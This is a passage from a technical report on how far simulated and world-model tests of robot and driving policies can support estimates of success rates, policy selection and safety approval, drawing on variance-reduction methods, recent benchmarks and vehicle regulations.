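| The largest rank violations, by task and for the averages | Choosing among only some of the policies |
| The decision, policies and tasks that the validation covers | Knowing where the guarantee applies |

A correlation is optional on this list. A paper that reports one should state whether it is pooled or within-task and give other results alongside it.

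The full tables are the most useful item, and they take almost no effort to publish because researchers need them to calculate any of the metrics. The last item is most often missing. For example, SIMPLER's code page recommends the simulated tests for "checkpoint selection" without stating how much a developer could lose by relying on them, and none of the sources that Viola examined fully describes the decision its validation is meant to support.

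## Estimating one policy's real success rate with matched trials

A developer can estimate one policy's real success rate by combining a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. How much the simulation helps depends on the episode-level correlation, which measures how closely the policy's real and simulated outcomes agree across matched episodes. Episodes are matched if they start from the same conditions, such as the same object in the same position. The correlations in earlier sections compare average success rates across policies, and they can be perfect even when the episode-level correlation is zero.

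### The right success rate on the wrong episodes

Suppose a simulator gets every policy's success rate exactly right. Across policies, r is then 1, and MMRV and the mean absolute error are both 0. For a policy with a success rate of 80%, 100 matched episodes could still turn out like this:

| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Success on the robot** | 64 | 16 |
| **Failure on the robot** | 16 | 4 |

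The policy succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes both in simulation and on the robot. But the episode-level correlation is zero, because the policy succeeds on the robot in 80% of the episodes that succeed in simulation (64 of 80) and in 80% of those that fail in simulation (16 of 20).

With only 20 real trials, the developer may have happened to choose easy starting positions. Simulating those positions would not reveal this, because the simulated outcomes are unrelated to the real ones. The simulation can't make the estimate from this policy's real trials more precise. The developer could use the simulated rate instead, but would have to assume that the simulator is as accurate for this policy as it was for earlier ones.

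Conversely, a simulator that underestimates a policy's success rate by 30 percentage points can still be useful here if it fails mostly from the starting positions that are hard for the real robot.

### Correcting the real average

The method of control variates reduces the noise in one average by using a related quantity whose average is easier to measure. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) had already used it to plan robot movements.

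Let Ȳ be the policy's average result in n real episodes and S̄ its average in the n matched simulated episodes. The developer also runs many more simulated episodes, drawn from the same range of conditions, with an average of S*. The estimate of the real success rate is

estimate = Ȳ − β (S̄ − S*)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 of 100 real episodes, 60 of the 100 matched simulated ones, and 55% of 10,000 further simulated ones. The difference between 60% and 55% suggests that the 100 starting positions were easier than average. With β = 1, the estimate falls from 70% to 65%, and with β = 0.5, it falls to 67.5%.

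To find the best β, let σ_Y and σ_S be the standard deviations of single real and simulated outcomes, and ρ the episode-level correlation. If the large simulated sample is big enough to treat S* as exact, then

variance of the estimate = (σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Yσ_S + β²σ_S²) / n

This is lowest when β = ρσ_Y/σ_S. Substituting that value gives

lowest variance = (1 − ρ²) σ_Y² / n

Real trials alone have a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ².

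| Episode-level correlation | Variance compared with real trials alone | Width of the confidence interval | Matched trials as precise as 100 real trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 75 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% | 2 |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of real trials needed by only a quarter. The last row is theoretical, because two trials are too few to estimate β.

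The large simulated sample also adds some noise. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with n real episodes, m additional simulated episodes and the best β, the factor becomes 1 − ρ² × m/(m + n). If m = n, even a perfect correlation only halves the variance.

### Why the simulator can be biased

Prediction-powered inference is the same idea with a confidence interval attached. Statisticians developed it to combine a few reliable measurements with many machine predictions. In its basic form β is 1, and the estimate can be written as

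estimate = S* + (Ȳ − S̄)

The first term is the simulated success rate. The term in brackets, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error on the matched episodes. If the simulator underestimates the policy's success rate by 30 points, the rectifier adds about 30 points back.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is. The matched and additional episodes come from the same range of conditions, so S̄ and S* have the same expected value and their difference adds no bias. Even a simulator that decided success by flipping a coin would give an unbiased, though noisier, estimate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used equivalent formulas to combine a small survey with information about the whole population.

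But with β fixed at 1, a simulator whose outcomes correlate weakly with real ones makes the estimate less precise than real trials alone. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that from real trials alone, so a correlation of 0.3 increases it by 40% and a correlation of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing β from the data, and describes the resulting estimator as "never worse than classical inference".

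Mani and colleagues show that this guarantee holds only for large samples. With few real trials, β is a noisy estimate, and using the same trials both to choose β and to estimate the success rate makes the confidence interval too narrow. For normally distributed data, the adjusted method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 real trials and 0.13 for 60. Splitting the data to avoid the bias raises these thresholds to 0.35 and 0.19.

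### SureSim's tests on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to robot policies. Their method, SureSim, uses β = 1 and calculates intervals that hold for any sample size if the scores have known upper and lower limits. They tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm. The first was a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It was trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The second was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box.

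The researchers tested how well each policy handled about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it in the simulator in the same position as the real object. A successful grasp earned 0.5 and a completed task earned 1. The additional simulated trials used up to 2,100 objects from a public object library.

A single simulated trial predicts a single real trial poorly, partly because the policies' actions involve some randomness. The group therefore used the same random seed in the simulated and real trials and averaged 20 simulated runs, with starting positions spread over a 2 cm square around the real starting position.

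For each result, they drew 60 matched pairs from their data, calculated a 90% confidence interval, and repeated this 100 times. For the diffusion policy, each pair consists of an object's average score over five real attempts and its average over 100 simulated ones, so 60 pairs represent 300 real attempts.

| Test | Average real score | Episode-level correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
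|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulated objects narrowed the average interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variance of the differences is about half that of the real scores, so the formula above would predict a saving of nearly half the real trials. The actual saving is smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals have to hold for small samples and any pattern of scores, which makes them wider.

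In the last test, simulation didn't help. It was not especially biased, with an average score of 0.932 against 0.983 on the robot, but π0 almost always succeeded from these three positions, and the simulation didn't predict its few failures. Subtracting the simulated scores only added noise, which doubled the variance.

The two π0 tests use the same policy and simulator and differ only in whether they include the fourth, harder starting position. π0 scored only about 0.35 there, based on the published averages. The gap between that position and the other three accounts for over half the variation in real scores in the four-position test. The simulation looks useful largely because π0 also scores lower from the fourth position in simulation. A developer could remove that part of the variation without a simulator by giving each position a fixed share of the real trials. Based on the published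 variances, this would have helped more than the simulation did.

### Why Sim2Val's driving metrics are easier to predict

Luo and colleagues obtained much larger gains at NVIDIA. They rebuilt scenes from one driving policy's recorded real drives in a simulator that generates new camera views from the recorded ones. The simulator replayed the first two seconds of each recording, then the policy drove for eight seconds. They compared the simulated and real drives by the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the average distance from the center of the lane.

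| Scenes | Measurement | Matched scenes | Additional simulated scenes | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections | Distance from lane center | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curvy roads | Distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curvy roads | Distance from lane center | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

All the correlations were above 0.9. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 scenes instead of 138. The amount of simulation limited this gain, because with fewer than six additional simulated scenes per real one, even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.995 would reduce it by 99%.

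These measurements are easier to predict than success or failure because they are continuous and depend heavily on the scene. The published variance implies that the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections has a standard deviation of about 12 meters, so the simulation could add an error of about 1.2 meters and still reach a correlation of 0.995. In a grasping task, an error of a few millimeters can change the score from 1 (success) to 0 (failure). The driving simulation also starts from a recording of the same scene and has only eight seconds to diverge from it.

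Chance limits how well any simulator can predict success or failure. If a policy has an 80% chance of success from every starting position, the episode-level correlation is zero even in a perfect simulator, because nothing about the starting position predicts which attempts will fail. Suppose the policy always succeeds from half of the positions and succeeds 60% of the time from the other half. A perfect simulator then has a correlation of 0.25 if it runs each position once, and at most 0.5 if it averages many runs. A correlation of 0.25 would reduce the variance by only 6%, while 0.5 would reduce it by 25%. Averaging repeated simulated runs, as SureSim does, can therefore help.

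Sim2Val's other experiments had weaker correlations. One used a driving simulation to predict the results of another that needed more compute. The correlation was about 0.43 for the yes-or-no outcome of whether the car came within one second of a collision. Another experiment compared a four-legged robot's speed errors in simulation and reality. These errors are continuous, but the correlation was only 0.07, so continuous measurements can still be weakly correlated if the simulator doesn't reproduce what makes them vary.

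Luo and colleagues raised the robot's correlation to 0.62 by training a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. They write that reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. This overstates the gain because it leaves out the 50 matched trials used to train the network. The variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%, so about 6% more real tests would have given the same precision without simulation.

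### MetaFine's protocol and its measured gain

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built prediction-powered inference into MetaFine, a benchmark for precise tasks such as gripping a specified part of an object. A research group scans its workspace with a phone and uploads the scan, which MetaFine turns into a simulated scene. The benchmark draws the starting conditions at random and selects which of them the group must also test on its robot, so that the group can't choose the easy ones.

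Xu and colleagues tested the protocol with two policies, π0 and π0.5, that had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each policy they ran 1,000 additional simulated trials and three separate sets of 20 matched trials. They also ran 300 real trials as a reference.

| Policy | Three estimates from real trials alone | Three estimates with simulation | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
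| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

For π0.5, simulation reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points and the largest error from 10.0 to 6.0 points. For π0, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 2.9 points and the largest error from 5.3 to 3.3 points.

Three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably, and judging by the group's own data, the gain would probably not recur. Real and simulated outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 matched pairs for π0.5 and 15 of the 60 for π0. The episode-level correlations are therefore only about 0.32 and 0.48, too low for a method with β = 1 to help. Based on these counts, the standard deviation of the estimates should be about 12.5 points with simulation and 10.4 without it for π0.5, and 11.3 and 10.9 for π0.

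Estimates this similar for both policies would be unusual by chance, so the three sets may not have been fully independent. With the best β, the same correlations would reduce the variance by about 10% for π0.5 and 23% for π0, which is more realistic for this task.

### What the method requires

Both the matched and the additional episodes must be sampled at random from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Luo and colleagues warn that real test data often contain too many unusual or dangerous situations. A confidence interval calculated from such data is for the success rate under the test conditions, not in normal use.

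SureSim met this requirement only approximately, because its additional objects came from a different source than its real ones. In the four-position test, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the matched objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. The method corrects for this gap by lowering the real score from 0.825 to about 0.777, on the assumption that the matched objects were easier than average. If the additional objects were harder than those the robot will handle, or their 3D models were worse, this correction introduces an error that the confidence interval doesn't cover.

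Each policy also needs its own real trials, because a simulator's bias can differ even between checkpoints of the same model. Earlier data can still help predict which episodes will be difficult. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on results from five earlier versions of a driving policy, then combined its predictions with 200 tests of the current version. This reduced the variance by 38.4%, although the reference was a driving simulator, not real roads.

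The same approach can work without exact matching, which is often impractical. In a block-stacking task, X4Val couldn't reproduce the real blocks' positions in simulation without motion-tracking equipment. Instead, it trained a network on 5,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones to predict success from the first camera image. It also photographed 200 more real arrangements of the blocks without running the policy, and these photographs replaced the large simulated sample. X4Val always kept the real trials used to correct a prediction separate from those used to train the predictor, because a network's errors on its training data are misleadingly small.

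Matching is less useful for comparing two policies if they soon behave differently. In Ariq and Ahmad's test with the walking figure, the world model's errors on two policies started from the same state had a correlation of 0.164 for the pairs that visited the most similar situations, but only 0.024 for the pairs that visited the most different ones.

The formulas in this section estimate an average. Both NVIDIA papers leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work.

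## What a safety decision needs from a simulated test

Before approving a policy for work near people, someone has to judge how often it will do harm. Simulated tests can help, mainly by exposing hazards before anyone gets hurt. But a high correlation or a low MMRV gives almost no information about how often a policy fails harmfully on a real robot.

### Why a good ranking can't justify approval

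Approving a policy means comparing its rate of harmful failure, in the conditions where it will operate, with some limit. Earlier sections showed that Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and MMRV don't determine that rate for any policy. If both claims are true, even perfect values of these metrics can't justify approval.

Suppose three policies cause harm in 1, 2 and 3 of every 1,000 real episodes, and an evaluator predicts exactly those rates. It predicts the same rates for three other policies, which actually cause harm in 101, 102 and 103 of every 1,000 episodes. Within each group, r, ρ and τ are 1 and MMRV is 0. If the limit on harm is 10 in every 1,000 episodes, only the first three policies meet it, but the evaluator predicts that all six do.

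A developer can use the real trials in a validation to estimate the harm rate of each policy tested. But those trials then justify the approval, and the correlation between simulated and real results adds nothing to that justification.

Bias and mean absolute error measure how far simulated success rates are from real ones, but they are usually too coarse for safety limits. The PrimeSim world model had a mean absolute error of 2.8 percentage points, which is excellent for predicting task success but 28 times as large as a limit of one harmful failure in 1,000 episodes (0.1%).

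### A rule that a new policy be no worse than the old one

Some rules set no fixed limit and only require a new system to be as safe as an existing one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Order does matter under such a rule, so a ranking metric is relevant, but it may not be enough.

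However, the rule concerns the order of one pair of policies, while the metrics summarize a whole set. Suppose a developer already uses RT-1 at 15% of training to pick up Coke cans and wants to replace it with the converged version. In SIMPLER's simulation, the converged version fails about half as often, 14% of the time compared with 29%. In the real trials, it failed more often, 11 times out of 75 compared with 6. That difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the predicted improvement. The r of 0.976 across all six policies doesn't help the developer choose between these two.

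The developer also needs a margin, the largest increase in harm that the rule would tolerate, because no test can prove that two rates are exactly equal. Small margins require many trials. If both policies cause harm once in 1,000 episodes and the margin is one more case per 1,000, the usual approximation gives about 12,000 real trials of each policy for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. If the old policy has been used long enough that its rate is practically certain, the new one needs only about 6,200 trials.

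The old policy's real record also determines whether "no worse" is good enough, since a new policy can easily match a dangerous one. If each version only has to stay within the margin of the previous one, harm can increase with every update. Ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points would add one point in total. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference prevents this accumulation.

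Simulation is most useful here when the new policy is a minor update, because the simulator's errors on the old and new versions may largely cancel. But the update may have changed a behavior that the simulator reproduces badly, so the developer still needs real trials of the new version.

### Success-rate metrics near 100%

When all the policies nearly always succeed, metrics in units of success rate become small even if the evaluator makes the worst possible choice. In this invented example, the evaluator completely reverses the order of three policies:

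| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Real failures per 10,000 episodes | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.980 | 10 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.990 | 100 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.980 | 0.999 | 200 | 0.019 |

A developer who trusts the evaluator picks policy C, which fails 20 times as often as policy A. For a robot that performs 1,000 tasks a day, that is 20 failures a day instead of one. Yet all of the evaluator's metrics look excellent. The MMRV is 0.016, lower than SimFoundry's average of 0.018, the mean absolute error is 0.013, the bias is zero and the selection regret is 0.019.

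The correlations do reveal the reversal, since ρ and τ are −1 and r is close to −1. But they depend on real success rates that a typical validation can't measure. With 75 real trials per policy, there is about a one-in-ten chance that none of the three policies fails. All three would then have a measured success rate of 100%, making the correlations undefined and MMRV zero, whatever the evaluator predicted.

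For reliable policies, the ratio between predicted and real failure rates is more informative than the difference between success rates. An evaluator that predicts 1 failure per 1,000 episodes when the real number is 20 is wrong by a factor of 20, although the success rate it predicts is off by only 1.9 percentage points.

### What a run without failures proves

If a policy causes harm with probability p in each episode, the chance of n independent episodes without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean run satisfies

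(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So np ≈ 3, which gives the rule of three:

upper limit on the harm rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

SIMPLER's protocol has far too few real trials to support a strict limit on harm. A policy that caused no harm in all 75 Coke can trials could still cause harm in up to 4% of episodes. For the apple task, which has 27 trials, the upper limit is 11%.

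The next table shows how many clean trials each limit requires. The last column assumes 850 episodes a day, roughly the AutoEval station's rate when running around the clock.

| Limit on harmful failures | Real trials needed, all without harm | Time on one robot station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | Nearly 10 years |

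A single harmful failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need over 50% more trials. A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. To have a 90% chance of completing 3,000 trials without harm, it needs a true harm rate of about 1 in 28,000.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that somebody notices every harmful failure. It also applies only to the policy that ran in the trials, so strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero after retraining.

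Three million simulated episodes without harm would put an upper bound on the harm rate in the simulator but not on the robot, because the simulator may never produce the situation that causes the harm. Combining matched real and simulated trials, as described in the previous section, doesn't solve this. If harm occurs once in 1,000 real episodes, 100 matched trials will probably contain no harmful episode, so they can't show whether the simulator would have predicted one.

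### Why overrating safety costs more

If an evaluator makes a safe policy look dangerous, the developer loses time running more real tests, which will probably reveal the mistake. But if it makes a dangerous policy look safe, the developer may not discover the mistake until somebody gets hurt, perhaps after installing the policy on thousands of robots.

Let D be the cost of delaying a safe policy, H the cost of releasing an unsafe one, and q the probability that the policy is unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost only if qH is less than (1 − q)D, which means

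q < D / (D + H)

If releasing an unsafe policy is 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release a policy only if it has a less than 1% chance of being unsafe.

However, if an automated car would be safer than human drivers, delaying its release would lead to more deaths, and D should include them. The formula still applies, but release is then acceptable at a higher level of doubt.

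Mean absolute error counts overestimates and underestimates equally. SIMPLER's average underestimate on the Coke can task (12.5 points) is similar in size to the Cosmos-Surg-dVRK world model's average overestimate in suturing (14 points), but only the overestimate would encourage a hospital to trust a robot too early. A safety validation should therefore report the largest overestimate separately, with its confidence interval.

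### Completing a task is not the same as being safe

The earliest RT-1 checkpoint has a real success rate of 0.000 on SIMPLER's drawer tasks, but the operators stopped after two attempts for fear of damaging the robot. Two attempts are weak evidence even about success. If both failed, the data are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%. In the matched simulation, the checkpoint succeeded 13.9% of the time on the same tasks, including 27.8% for closing drawers. Neither success rate measures the risk of damage that made the operators stop.

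The SIMPLER paper mentions the stopped trials, but mainly as a complication for MMRV. A footnote to the results with visual variants says that the MMRV of 0.321 for closing drawers would probably have been lower if the trials had continued. The simulation ranks the checkpoint above Octo-Base, so any real successes would have narrowed the gap between them. For a safety decision, the fact that the operators stopped the test is more important than the success rate, and a results table should give it a separate entry.

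A robot can also cause harm while completing its task, for example by closing a laptop with scissors inside. Another robot might fail its task by doing the right thing, such as stopping because a hand is in the way. An evaluator could predict every success rate perfectly and still give no information about either case.

### Checking whether policies fail in the same way

A more relevant validation compares failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for agreement with a reference on the type of failure, the stage of the task at which it happens, and the change in conditions that triggers it. The reference was usually a simulator, either RoboTwin (20 two-armed tasks, five policies) or LIBERO (ten tasks, three policies). Only two tasks, sweeping trash and collecting clothes, used a real robot, the G1 humanoid.

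The group distinguishes planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. For each policy and task, the type frequency error is

½ × (|difference in planning failure rate| + |difference in execution failure rate|)

The stage frequency error adds up the differences in failure rate over all stages of a task, and ranges from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues also calculate correlations across policies, separately for success rates and for failures at each stage. As a baseline, they ran the reference simulator a second time and compared it with itself. These are the RoboTwin results for four of the seven world models:

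| Evaluator | Success-rate correlation | Failure-stage correlation | Type frequency error | Stage frequency error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 0.159 | 0.655 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 0.184 | 0.721 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.633 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 0.224 | 0.667 |

Over all seven models, the type frequency error ranges from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. DW05 is the only model with a moderately good success-rate correlation (0.597), and it barely predicts which policies fail at which stage (0.052). The other six predict both poorly. The evidence that agreement on success doesn't extend to failures therefore comes largely from one model and five policies, though the difference between DW05's two scores is large.

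In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. With a policy called FastWAM, 66% of the reference episodes failed when the robot tried to grasp the smallest block and 16% failed when it put a block down. DreamDojo predicted 6% for grasping and 46% for putting down. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve how the policy puts blocks down, when most of the failures came from grasping the smallest one.

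The frequency errors combine how often a policy fails with how it fails. If a world model doubles the rate of both kinds of failure from 10% to 20%, the type frequency error is 10 points, even though the mix of failures is right. Neither the types nor the stages measure severity, so dropping a cloth and dropping a knife both count as execution failures. For a safety decision, a developer could apply the same calculation to categories of harm, such as contact with a person or damage to the robot.

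The third test is closest to a safety question. For RoboTwin, the group found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with new random seeds. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world models underestimated the change. With one policy, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced success from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

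A simulated test can understate a change without overrating safety. In one LIBERO task, turning a book another 10° reduced success from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. A developer relying on these predictions would have been cautious at both angles but wouldn't have learned which was worse.

On the real G1 robot, the best world model depended on the task. A2World had the highest failure-stage correlation for sweeping trash, 0.467, but only 0.055 for collecting clothes. Each value comes from four versions of a policy, and the real-robot test was not repeated, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

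### Which changes make a policy fail

A policy may work well until the lighting changes or somebody moves an object. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tests whether simulators correctly predict which changes reduce performance the most. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies take camera images and a written instruction as input. The researchers ran five of them on nine tabletop tasks, on a real robot and in three simulators, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be handled.

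For each policy, they scaled sensitivity from 0 for the least damaging kind of change to 1 for the most damaging, with the others placed proportionally in between. They then averaged the results over the policies.

| Test | Appearance | Wording | Layout | Unfamiliar object | Average ρ for ranking policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
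| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested | 0.40 |

REALM put the four kinds of change in the right order. A developer who used VLA-Arena would worry most about layout and too little about unfamiliar objects. REALM also ranked the policies best, and the researchers conclude that reliable simulators "should make policies fail like the real world". That is a sensible aim, but three simulators are too few to establish a general link between ordering the changes correctly and ranking policies well.

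Averages also hide large differences in results between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed (ρ = 1) but no better than chance when the appearance changed (ρ = 0). A safety reviewer should look at the result for appearance if the robot will work in changing light.

However, the sensitivity measure, like r, discards the level of success. Suppose a policy's real success rates under the four kinds of change are 99%, 98%, 97% and 95%, and a simulator predicts 80%, 60%, 40% and 0%. Both sets give sensitivities of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the agreement is perfect even though the simulator predicts that the policy will always fail in a condition where it succeeds 95% of the time. The measure would also fail to reveal the opposite and dangerous error, where the simulator predicts success but the real policy fails.

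The real success rates are also imprecise. With five real trials per task, each policy had at most 45 trials for each kind of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of at least 7 percentage points.

The researchers also trained the policies further on a few demonstrations from REALM. This raised the average ρ from 0.70 to 0.875 and reduced the average error in sensitivity from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best, while 20 made the sensitivities less accurate than no extra training. This adjustment is useful for choosing between policies, but for approving one it has the same drawback as the retraining for PolaRiS, because the policy in the simulated test is no longer the policy that will run on the robot.

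### Searching for hazards

A simulated test contributes most to safety when it finds a specific hazard. The Google DeepMind researchers who built the Veo world model searched for scenes where a robot had to understand its surroundings to follow an instruction safely. They generated images paired with instructions, then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter the pairs. A pair passed only if the scene contained a hazard, the danger depended on both the image and the instruction, and something was ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it.

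This search found the two unsafe behaviors that *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes in detail, touching a hand and closing a laptop on scissors, and the real robot repeated them. Both involved the policy that had performed best of eight in ordinary scenes. The top-ranked policy can therefore still behave dangerously, though this doesn't mean that the other seven were safer.

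If a real robot repeats an unsafe behavior found in the world model, the policy is capable of that behavior, whatever the correlation between simulated and real results. The developer has to fix it or prevent the situation in which it occurs. Counting unsafe episodes wouldn't show how often the behavior would occur in normal use, because the researchers deliberately looked for difficult scenes. An unsafe behavior that appears only in the world model is a reason to test further, since the generated video may be wrong.

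Finding no hazards proves much less. The policy may be safe, the search may have missed the dangerous scenes, or the world model may have shown a harmless outcome where the real one would be harmful. The last possibility is a concern with Veo because it has difficulty simulating contact between objects, and many injuries would happen through contact. The rule of three doesn't apply to the real robot here because the scenes are neither real trials nor a random sample of normal use.

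To judge how strong the evidence from a clean search is, a reader would need to know how many scenes the researchers tried, how many unsafe behaviors they found, and how many of those they could reproduce. The paper gives none of these totals. Testing the search on hazards already found with real robots would also help. Even if a simulator reproduced ten out of ten known hazards, it could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, by the same calculation as for clean trials.

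### What driving regulators require

Regulators of automated cars accept simulation as part of a larger body of evidence. The EU's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, including ordinary traffic, rare critical situations and component failures. It also requires them to report data from vehicles in use.

The regulation has a separate part on the credibility of the simulation software behind the evidence, which the European Commission calls virtual toolchains. According to Validas' *Digital Twin Qualification*, a vendor's guide, manufacturers must verify the code and calculations and check the simulation against real conditions.

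*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. It lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. In return, it added safety requirements and scenario tests specific to parking. It did not change the part on simulation credibility.

The United Nations is introducing similar rules for more countries. Its vehicle standards forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. As of early December, the regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified member countries of the draft on July 30, and it takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them object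 within six months (United Nations, 2026).

The forum also worked on a companion text called Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarizes its requirements as virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case, and monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) summarizes an explanation of the draft UN regulation that the European Commission proposed in April. Under that proposal, assessors may use simulation to check a manufacturer's claims, but the checks should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation software.

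These rules apply to road vehicles, but a robot developer could follow the same approach. The manufacturer must make a case for one system in stated conditions, support it with several kinds of tests, and keep collecting evidence after release. A high rank correlation among several driving systems could at most help show that the simulator is credible for comparing them.

### The evidence each decision needs

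| Decision | Evidence needed | What simulation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoints to try on the robot next | Correct order among the good policies, and a limit on selection regret | Most of the evidence, if the validation covered similar policies and tasks |
| Which part of a policy to improve | Real failures by type, stage and condition | Likely causes, if the evaluator reproduces known failures |
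| What success rate to promise a buyer | Real trials of that policy in the buyer's conditions | A narrower confidence interval, if matched episodes agree |
| Whether to replace a policy already in use | The old policy's real harm record, a margin, and real trials of the new policy | An early warning that the new policy is worse |
| Whether a policy is safe enough to test near people | Hazards found so far, proof that the fixes work, and a reliable way to stop the robot | A search for hazards without risk to anyone |
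| Whether to approve a policy for general use | An upper confidence limit on its real harm rate, below a limit set in advance, and monitoring after release | Coverage of rare or dangerous scenarios, within the simulator's tested scope |
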